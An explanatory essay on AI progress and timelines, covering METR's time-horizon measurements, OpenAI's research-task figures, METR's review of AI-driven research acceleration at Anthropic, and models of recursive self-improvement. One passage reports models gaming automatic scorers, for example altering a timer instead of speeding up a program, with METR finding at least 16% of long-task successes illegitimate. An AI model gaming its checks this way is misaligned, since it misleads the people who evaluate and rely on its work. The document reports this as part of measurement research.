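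Sutskever said that his company, Safe Superintelligence, could do more with its $3 billion than it seemed, because larger rivals spend so much on products and serving customers. Anthropic has since published accounts that weaken this point. It spent nearly $6 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If Sutskever's claim is true, it would help companies like Safe Superintelligence, with a few billion dollars and excellent researchers, before it helped anyone smaller.

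### What a tiny model can do

The best recent example of an idea achieving more than scale is the Tiny Recursive Model, released in October 2025 by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal. It has 7 million parameters, about one hundred-thousandth as many as V3. It solves puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids and applying it to a new one.

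The model starts with a rough answer and a set of working notes in the form of numbers. It updates the notes several times by running the puzzle, the current answer and the notes through a small network, then uses the notes to revise the answer. It repeats this cycle up to 16 times. The network has only two layers, which the model reuses at each step instead of passing the information through many different layers, as a larger network would.

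Jolicoeur-Martineau reported that the model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, two predecessors of the games in ARC-AGI-3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best general models of the time, had scored 37% and 5%. Training Jolicoeur-Martineau's model took about three days on four H100s, which would cost less than $600 at $2 an hour for each H100.

However, the tiny model can only solve the kind of puzzle it was trained on. It can't read a sentence, and Jolicoeur-Martineau had to train separate networks for Sudoku and for mazes. It also has to train on the example grids from the puzzles it will be tested on, in many rotated and recoloured versions, whereas a general model gets only the examples in its prompt. The model shows that some reasoning needs very few parameters if a person prepares the problem well. Nobody has shown that the same method works for the broad knowledge and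 varied tasks that any definition of AGI includes.

Its lead didn't last, either. By April 2026, according to CAISI, GPT-5.5 had scored 79% on ARC-AGI-2 and even DeepSeek's V4 Pro had scored 46%, although neither was built for such puzzles.

### Whether large laboratories would take the method over

The main reply to Byrnes and Sutskever is that if a small group found a cheap method, large companies would get it too. They read the same papers, hire the same researchers and can test far more ideas. According to Epoch AI, many of the most important inventions have come from large companies, including the transformer from Google and reasoning models from OpenAI. When a small group makes a discovery first, a large company can buy the group. Within months of AlexNet's success, Google bought the start-up that the three inventors had formed.

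Companies can also copy each other's advances quickly. OpenAI showed its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. Anthropic needed only about two weeks, according to hearsay reported by Epoch AI. Copying should be no slower when the inventor is small and the copier has ten times as many chips. Many efficiency gains grow with scale, so the larger company would often get more out of the same idea.

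The strength of this reply depends on how much warning the method gives. If early versions are visibly promising, their inventors will publish them or use them to raise money, and large companies will have years to join in. On Byrnes's account, there would be little to notice. Large companies would not try to buy a team whose results looked like a toy, and a team that understood what it had could finish the work before anyone else took it seriously. If the team kept its method secret, the leading companies would also lack the details they need to copy it.

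A small team would still have built AGI even if larger companies copied its method, though it would lose its advantage because those companies could run far more copies of the system. If AGI could run on a few chips, the large companies couldn't keep it to themselves any more easily than the inventors could. Anyone who learned the method could use it, including people with no more money than the original team.

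## Whether progress on tests carries over to real work

People who expect AGI within a few years and people who expect it decades from now mostly accept the same test results, but they disagree about how much they can infer from those results about ordinary work. METR's time horizon is central to the dispute because it expresses a test result in hours of human labour, so people are tempted to compare it with a job. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", although the group's model now relies more on coding uplift.

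### How METR measures a time horizon

METR tests AI agents on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task comes with complete instructions, and a program can score the result. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of these tasks as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Each AI agent attempts every task six times.

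METR fits a curve to the agent's results, which gives its chance of success on a task of any length. In a simple form, the curve is:

- chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve gives 80%. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put the best public models of early 2026 at about 12 hours for 50% and 1.5 hours for 80%. Those two figures imply that k is 2/3, which gives these chances of success:

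- tasks of 1.5 hours: 80%
- tasks of 6 hours: 61%
- tasks of 12 hours: 50%
- tasks of 48 hours: 28%

A model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so it can do some tasks that take a person a week and still fail one in five that take 90 minutes. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks a model can do consistently can get far more reliable work from it than its average success rate suggests.

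### How fast the horizon is growing

The table gives METR's 50% horizon for some leading models. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from January 2026, before METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent values by up to a quarter.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
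| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR first estimated, in March 2025, that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth since 2024 has been faster, but the exact rate depends on the tasks. When METR (2026) added new tasks and removed faulty ones in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 for the same models. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and those of some GPT-4 versions fell sharply, so the measured growth between them was faster.

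The latest figure comes from a METR report of 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and says GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets, but no slowdown has appeared yet.

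Small differences in the doubling time matter less than they seem to over short periods. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings:

- at 89 days each: 10 months
- at 3.6 months each: 12 months
- at 7 months each: 2 years

It is harder to say what a month-long horizon would mean. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, by a METR researcher, compares it to a new hire's first project, or what a researcher who has just changed teams could do in a month. The author wouldn't extend the trend much further, because AI would by then be speeding up its own development. Todd similarly argues that AI able to do multi-week research engineering tasks would be close to accelerating AI research, since each researcher could direct ten digital engineers. But a commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* thought that even a one-year horizon at 50% success would very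 likely not be enough to automate AI research. People who agree about the trend can therefore still disagree by years about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about how long a horizon it requires.

### Why the newest figures are unreliable

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because few of the tasks behind these figures are that long. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, METR has to guess from the shape of the curve the task length at which its success rate would drop to half. The 12-hour estimate for early 2026 has a range of 5 to 61 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or more than a year of progress at the recent rate.

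Cheating adds to the uncertainty. A model asked to make a program run faster might alter the timer instead, and an automatic scorer would count this as a success. METR therefore searches the runs for such tricks and has people review them. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, METR judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. If a model seems to succeed 60% of the time at some length, discarding 16% of the successes leaves about 50%. On the curve above, its true horizon is then 54% of the one its apparent successes would give. In June METR did not regard its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as robust, because they depended on how it scored cheating.

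These faults make the latest horizons uncertain, but they can't account for the trend. GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes, so even if Mythos Preview's were 8 hours rather than 16, the horizon would have grown more than a hundredfold in three years.

### Where METR's tasks differ from a job

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) said it was unclear how rising capabilities corresponded to real-world effects. Models at the time could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. METR has never claimed that a model with an eight-hour horizon can do a day's work in an office.

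One difference is that METR's professionals start each task without the context an employee would have. An engineer who knows the code might finish the same job much sooner. METR describes its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. The tasks are also tidier than most work, where an employee often has to find out what a colleague wants, decide which complaints to ignore and judge when a draft is good enough. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

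The November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was partly an attempt to measure this difference. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one of these, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results.

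The gap fits the argument that AI improves fastest where a computer can check its answers. The finding that no design was useful is strong evidence that AI can't yet do this part of a researcher's job. But it is weak evidence about when AI will be able to, because it doesn't show how close the models came or whether they were closer than a year earlier.

Measures of the pace of AI research can have the same problem. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is based on scores on well-specified tests, as Mother Jones points out.

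### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe how often their agents finish real work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That definition has no success rate. An update in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gave estimates of how often agents complete tasks without human help:

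| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the assignments to monitor training runs but 35% of those to launch them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The lowest figure, 25%, was for writing code for the systems that run finished models. Agents therefore did worse at this kind of coding than at communication or analysis, although coding is supposed to be what AI does best. Code that has to work inside a large existing system may be quite unlike the self-contained programs in a benchmark.

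In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published in November, the technology writer Ramez Naam used the companies' figures to argue that METR's chart gives a badly misleading picture of AI's abilities at work. He first found that the companies' agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure was adjusted upward to account for ambiguous or impossible assignments and for faulty tools.

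He then estimated what METR's test would show for the same companies' models. Across the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles about once for every five points on the ECI, so an ECI score gives an approximate horizon. His estimates were roughly 9 hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times its real figure, and 6 hours for Google, which is 41 times its real figure. By his reckoning, the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than a hundred times too high.

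Part of this gap comes from how the two sides measure human time. Naam acknowledges that an expert may be as much as ten times faster than the professionals METR employs. Dividing by ten leaves gaps of about threefold and fourfold. His comparison also uses horizons predicted from the ECI rather than measured ones. METR measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, which is only about 12 times OpenAI's figure, though OpenAI's October models were newer and would presumably do better on METR's test.

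The gap is sensitive to bad assignments because it is measured at an 80% success rate. If 15% of the tasks researchers hand over are impossible as stated, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 20% are impossible, it has to succeed at all of the others. Naam's adjustment should remove some of this effect. But a good employee would notice that an assignment made no sense and ask about it, so a failure on an ambiguous task isn't always the researcher's fault.

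### Whether the gap is growing

A constant gap would only delay the early dates. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew dramatically more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

As a rough check, the calculation below fits a METR-style curve to the figures OpenAI published for March and October. It treats the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale. The last column extends each trend to tasks that take a working month.

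| Success rate | March | October | Doubling time | Reaches one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months | 2029 |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | 2041 |
| 80%, if agents had done 48% of the 2-to-4-hour tasks in October, not 46% | 13 minutes | 26 minutes | 7 months | 2031 |

The same data can thus support either side, because the 50% horizon grew almost as fast as on METR's test while the 80% horizon grew very little. Agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, so their success rate now falls less steeply as tasks get longer. One explanation is that agents now fail mostly for reasons that have little to do with length, such as misunderstanding what the researcher wanted.

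The 80% result is also fragile, because it requires extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the table. Changing one number by two percentage points moves the final date by about ten years. The 50% result is steadier, since October's 46% is already close to 50%. Naam's conclusion may still be right, but it needs several more months of data, preferably with many short tasks.

OpenAI warned that part of the improvement might come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Researchers who learn which tasks agents are good at will delegate more of those tasks, which raises the success rate even if the agents don't improve. But researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids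 this problem, so it is worth continuing to use alongside company data.

Sceptics quickly took up Naam's figures. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, cited them in reply to a critic who had argued for short timelines from METR's chart and the ECI. The most relevant answer from the other side predates Naam's article. Naam himself acknowledges that *AI 2027* had said horizons on real work could be much shorter than on METR's tasks. *AI 2027* therefore didn't overlook the difference, but this doesn't answer the claim that the difference is growing.

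### Judging the finished work

Another way to measure progress is to check whether a client would accept an AI's work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to complete, including animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. Human judges compared each result with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work for 2.5% of the projects.

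Half of those projects had taken the freelancers more than 11.5 hours. For a model with a 50% horizon of 3.6 hours, such as GPT-5, a curve like METR's would predict about 30% success on software tasks of that length, but scores on these projects were close to zero. So we can't infer much from a software horizon about how a model will do on a project that requires a floor plan or a film. The test predates all the 2026 models, and a score that low can rise slowly for a while and then very quickly, as Todd found with other benchmarks.

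Newer models have also fallen short at office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, where she works. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. This is evidence against treating the ECI, which Epoch AI publishes, as a measure of readiness for work. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a similar contrast in GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

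### What to expect if AGI is two years away, or twenty

We can't judge how far away AGI is from low scores on real work alone, because an AI two years from AGI could easily fail most freelance projects today if it was improving fast enough. The table therefore shows how each measure would probably change over the next year or so in the two cases. "AGI" here means AI that outperforms most professionals at non-physical work, which is roughly the LEAP panel's definition.

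| Measure | If AGI is two years away | If AGI is twenty years away |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | The horizon keeps doubling every four months or faster | It may do the same for years, or slow down |
| METR's judgement tasks | Staff find some AI-designed evaluations useful in 2027 | Nearly all designs remain useless while coding scores rise |
| Research tasks at OpenAI and Google | The 80% horizon starts doubling every two to three months | It doubles every two years or so, even if the 50% horizon grows faster |
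| Remote Labor Index | Clients would accept a large share of projects by the end of 2027 | Scores rise in a few categories and stay near zero in the rest |
| Epoch AI's office tasks | Leading models meet the employee standard within a year | New models top the ECI and still fall short |

The rate for research tasks assumes that AGI needs an 80% horizon of at least a working month on such tasks. Reaching that from 16 minutes in two years would take a little over nine doublings, or one every 2.6 months. METR's software tasks are the least useful row for telling the two cases apart, because a rising line is consistent with both. Results on judgement tasks are more informative. If models that master ever longer programming tasks also begin to design evaluations that METR's staff want to use, that would be hard to reconcile with the view that AI improves only where a program can check its answers.

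AI could automate most AI research before it does well on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, since an AI researcher needs no skill at animation or architecture. Kokotajlo's argument for short timelines depends on AI becoming good at research, so continued failure at designing evaluations would be much stronger evidence against it than continued failure at freelance projects.

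## Whether AI is speeding up AI research, and where that leads

AI companies already use their own models to help with AI research. Taken far enough, this could lead to an AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this recursive self-improvement, and says that the company hasn't reached it and that it isn't inevitable. AI could speed up research a great deal before that point. But until late 2026, outsiders had to rely mostly on the companies' own statements about how much AI was speeding up their research.

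### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

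METR held about fifteen interviews with staff and saw data that AI companies normally keep secret. Mowshowitz quotes the list of this data, which includes test scores for unreleased models, the history of Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency, the compute used for different kinds of training, headcounts, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it thought too sensitive.

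In return for this access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its overall conclusions and say which depended on redacted material. But much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. Other experts might have drawn different conclusions from it.

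Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

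METR's main evidence is its estimate that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's summary that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 in its Haiku 5.5 system card, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because METR included newer, unreleased models. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express.

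The confidence interval covers the uncertainty within one method of analysis. When METR tried other reasonable methods, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Such ratios depend heavily on the choice of baseline. If a company's scores now rise by 19 points a year, that is 1.9 times an earlier rate of 10 points, but only 1.4 times an earlier rate of 13.6. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speed-up look larger than it is.

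| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5x |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7x |
| METR, Anthropic's models on the AECI | 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) |
| METR, same data with other methods | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x (1.3x or 3x would not surprise it) |

Most of the METR staff who worked on the project agreed with the overall judgement, though some disagreed. It covers only "well-specified tasks", and METR is less sure about broader and vaguer work. The AECI favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in Anthropic's models. But METR says the index has sometimes understated how quickly AI's real-world effects were growing, and some growth rates had risen again shortly before the study ended.

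METR's staff hadn't expected much acceleration. Improvements tend to get harder to find, and progress depends on growth in compute, so a large speed-up requires some other input to grow unusually fast. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private. In August it published a risk report saying that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered an overall speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97x.

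METR's companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), says that the public version of Anthropic's report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

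### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 times the old pace. AI's 80% share of that is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the true speed-up is 1.4 times, the same share gives about 1.3 times.

METR reached its guess partly by ruling out the most obvious alternative, since it is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster. It thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's share has grown since. Staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

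Staff also used emoji reactions to answer informal polls on the company's Slack about how much AI helped them. In October they estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and making employees 12 times as productive doesn't make the company progress 12 times as fast, since experiments, for example, still take just as long to run.

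In a May review of an earlier risk report, METR had already criticised Anthropic's surveys for their small sample, coarse questions and framing. It had also found in its own research that people struggle to judge how much AI helps them.

Tadepalli reviewed METR's report in eight hours and thinks it would have taken him a full working week without AI, a fivefold speed-up. But that was one short stretch of work that suited AI unusually well. He also suspects that asking people for a multiple encourages high answers, since someone who claims to be 12 times as productive might hesitate to claim the equivalent gain of 1,100%.

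### Whether extra experiments explain it instead

Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely accepted METR's findings, but he later concluded that METR had overlooked an alternative. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute, which is used for trial runs. Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's in which, if experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast even with no additional help from AI.

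Tadepalli thinks Anthropic has almost certainly increased its experiment compute faster than usual. If AI lets a researcher prepare ten experiments a week instead of two, the company has good reason to give her enough chips to run all ten. Anthropic's accounts are consistent with this, since the share of its computing costs spent on serving customers fell over the year to mid-2026. But the accounts don't show how much of the rest went to experiments rather than to training or internal use of Claude.

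He also argues that AI can't be helping researchers as much as the polls suggest. In his original explanation of METR's result, he assumed that AI made each researcher seven times as fast, which gives an overall speed-up of about 1.6x in Greenblatt's model. He now points out that this assumption also implies that Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its experiment compute, than give up its best models.

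The 98% is less strange than it looks once speed and numbers are kept apart. Two researchers usually achieve less than one researcher working twice as fast, because they duplicate some work and have to wait for each other. Tadepalli's percentages fit a rule that a speed-up is worth its square in extra people:

- 7 times as fast is worth 7² = 49 times as many people
- the company could then lose 48 of every 49 researchers, or 98%, and break even

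When OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use the best current AI rather than the older GPT-5.2. By the same rule, AI that makes up for losing 40% of a team provides a speed-up of √(1 ÷ 0.6), or about 1.3x. Tadepalli calculates that this would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

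Tadepalli's two causes together don't explain METR's main estimate of 1.9x. If their effects multiply, they give about 1.4x (1.24 × 1.11), which matches METR's estimate for all developers. He expects AI's true contribution to be somewhat higher than the OpenAI survey implies. The survey also covers a different company and leaves out any help researchers were already getting from GPT-5.2.

How much AI has contributed depends heavily on which measurement of the speed-up is right. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, AI is probably responsible for much of the change, even if Tadepalli is right about experiments. If the figure is nearer 1.4 times, extra experiments could account for about half of the change. In either case, AI may be why Anthropic paid for the extra experiments. But a company has to keep buying chips to repeat the gain from extra experiments, whereas AIs that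 are better at research can improve their successors on the chips it already has.

Tadepalli's other evidence comes from Google DeepMind. In mid-2026 he had dismissed it as a contender because he believed that OpenAI and Anthropic would stay ahead by using better internal models for research. By November its new Gemini models scored very well on benchmarks. Yet DeepMind's own figures on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI assistance already determined which company progressed fastest, DeepMind should have found it hard to catch up.

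This is also evidence about who can build AGI. A leader that makes two years of ordinary progress each year gains a year on a rival that makes one. After a few years, even other very large companies would be too far behind to catch up. DeepMind's recovery suggests that this hasn't happened yet, but Tadepalli concedes that the gap between the companies' internal models may remain. DeepMind also has Google's money and chips, so its recovery is little evidence of whether small developers could catch up.

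### What Anthropic's automation index measures

Anthropic also estimates the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. Its estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* also gives the 26% figure. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

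Such a forecast depends on the shape of the curve. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 90% in about December 2027. An S-shaped curve through 1% and 26% reaches 90% around February 2027. Both dates would be too early if the last tasks turn out to be much harder to automate than the first. Two readings six months apart aren't enough to tell which of these possibilities is right.

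The index doesn't directly measure how much faster research gets, either. If people work only on the tasks that AI can't do, as in Kwa's model, those tasks get about 1.35 times as much human labour when the index is 26%, and ten times as much when it is 90%. Most of the gain therefore comes as the index approaches 100%, so a steady rise in the index could produce a sudden speed-up late on. The index also leaves out Claude's help with work that people lead.

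Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, so the index may contain those models' errors. A more basic problem, raised by a commenter on Redwood Research's blog, is that having AI changes what work a company does. If researchers started asking Claude for hundreds of charts that nobody would have bothered to make before, Claude would lead a larger share of the work and staff would feel much more productive, but the next model might arrive no sooner.

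### Davidson's feedback loop

If AI has doubled the pace of research, progress might settle at the new pace or continue to accelerate. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought thinks that people often confuse an early date for automating AI research with what happens afterwards. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's findings as strong evidence for an early date and moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. His argument breaks the feedback loop into three stages:

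| Stage | What has to happen | How METR's report changed Davidson's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Better models supply more research labour | Much stronger than he had thought |
| 2 | More labour adds to total research effort, even without more compute | Slightly stronger |
| 3 | More research effort produces better models | A bit stronger |

The loop then starts again with the better models. Davidson changed his mind most about how much research labour these models supply. Over the year that METR studied, Anthropic's scores rose by about as much as they had in the previous two years. He had expected so much additional research labour to require a much larger improvement.

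He is less sure how much the extra labour helps without extra compute. Some people think that progress depends almost entirely on whichever grows more slowly, labour or compute. On that view, adding any number of AI researchers would help very little without more chips. METR found that progress had roughly doubled in speed even though training compute was growing no faster than before, which counts against this view. A milder version, in which compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace, remains untested because nobody has reached that limit.

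On 12 November Davidson wrote that the doubling "rules out" the strong view of compute bottlenecks. Six days later he said only that it counted against the most extreme form of that view. The second claim is easier to defend, because METR's statement was about training compute. If Tadepalli is right that experiment compute grew unusually fast, then labour and compute both sped up, and we can learn little from the past year about what labour can do by itself.

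Davidson also considers that some methods may work only at large scale. Researchers with a fixed number of chips might never discover them, however many AI assistants they had. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks in methods, data or compute over the next twelve months, but its view of several possible bottlenecks changed during the study. Anthropic also redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't check it.

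The third stage concerns how much progress a given amount of research effort produces. Some of the acceleration in late 2025 seems to have come from improvements becoming easier to find, which suggests that research effort is more productive than Davidson had thought. He points out that sceptics about AI's contribution can't simply dismiss METR's report, because if AI labour didn't cause the speed-up, then either research became more productive or some other input, such as staff or experiment compute, grew much faster than usual.

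### A simple model of the loop

A small model shows what decides whether the loop speeds up or slows down. Suppose that AI does all the research, that the company's compute is fixed, and that S is the quality of its software, meaning its algorithmic efficiency. The model makes three assumptions:

- AI labour is proportional to software quality, so L = S in suitable units.
- Research output is L^r, where r is the return to research.
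- Improvements get harder to find in step with quality, so the growth rate of S is research output divided by S.

Putting these together gives:

- growth rate of S = L^r ÷ S = S^r ÷ S = S^(r − 1)

When S doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(r − 1), so the next doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the last:

- if r = 1.2: 2^(−0.2) ≈ 0.87
- if r = 1: 2^0 = 1
- if r = 0.7: 2^0.3 ≈ 1.23

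Progress therefore accelerates when the return to research is above 1, because the extra labour more than makes up for the greater difficulty. Below 1, progress slows down even though AI keeps getting better at research. The next table shows how much this matters over ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, if the first doubling takes three months.

| Return to research (r) | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | All ten doublings |
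|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.6 months | 1.7 months | 0.9 months | 17 months |
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 3.7 months | 6.9 months | 19.5 months | 7.6 years |

If r is 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that the formula predicts infinite quality after about 23 months. That is impossible, so progress must become slower than the formula implies before then, but we can't tell from the formula whether that happens after two doublings or twenty.

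Davidson's stages correspond to numbers in this model. Let a measure how fast labour rises with quality, and b how much labour adds to research effort when compute is fixed. The simple version sets both to 1. In general, the loop accelerates if a × b × r is greater than 1. Suppose that r is 1.2 but that the lack of extra compute reduces b to 0.6:

- with a = 1: 1 × 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, so each doubling takes about 21% longer than the last
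- with a = 1.5: 1.5 × 0.6 × 1.2 = 1.08, so each doubling takes about 5% less time

A compute bottleneck can make an accelerating loop slow down, but an unexpectedly large supply of AI labour can make it accelerate again. So although Davidson is much more confident than before about the labour, he still says the overall result could go either way. He considers an explosion less likely than the AI Futures Project seems to.

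METR's measurement doesn't show which side of the tipping point Anthropic is on. The model describes a company with fixed compute and no human researchers, whereas Anthropic is adding both chips and staff. AI is also doing a growing share of its work. This shift speeds up research even when r is 0.7, because it adds labour the company didn't have before. Observing the loop itself would require measuring how much progress better AI researchers produce when nothing else changes. METR reports that it saw no strongly diminishing returns, but the public can't verify this.

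### A one-off speed-up

Even if the loop slows down, automating AI research should make progress much faster for a while. Davidson's first version of the article put the gain at two to three times. Suppose that software quality doubles every five months before automation and that full automation makes research three times as fast. The first doubling afterwards takes 1.7 months. If r is 0.7, each later doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before:

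- first five doublings after automation: about 13 months
- the same five doublings at the old pace: 25 months
- sixth doubling after automation: 4.7 months, almost as slow as before

The company would thus gain about a year before progress returned to roughly its old speed, and by then its software would be 32 times as efficient as at the start. That could be enough to reach AGI if AGI is already close, but it would make little difference if AGI needs software a million times as efficient.

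### Practical limits on speed

A better method doesn't help with research until the company has used it to improve a model. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* lists the time needed to retrain models from scratch among the main things that might prevent very fast progress, along with diminishing returns and expensive experiments, but treats none of them as decisive. In the table above, the tenth doubling takes less than a month when r is 1.2, but a large training run can take several months. At that pace, the company could benefit quickly only from improvements it can add to an existing model.

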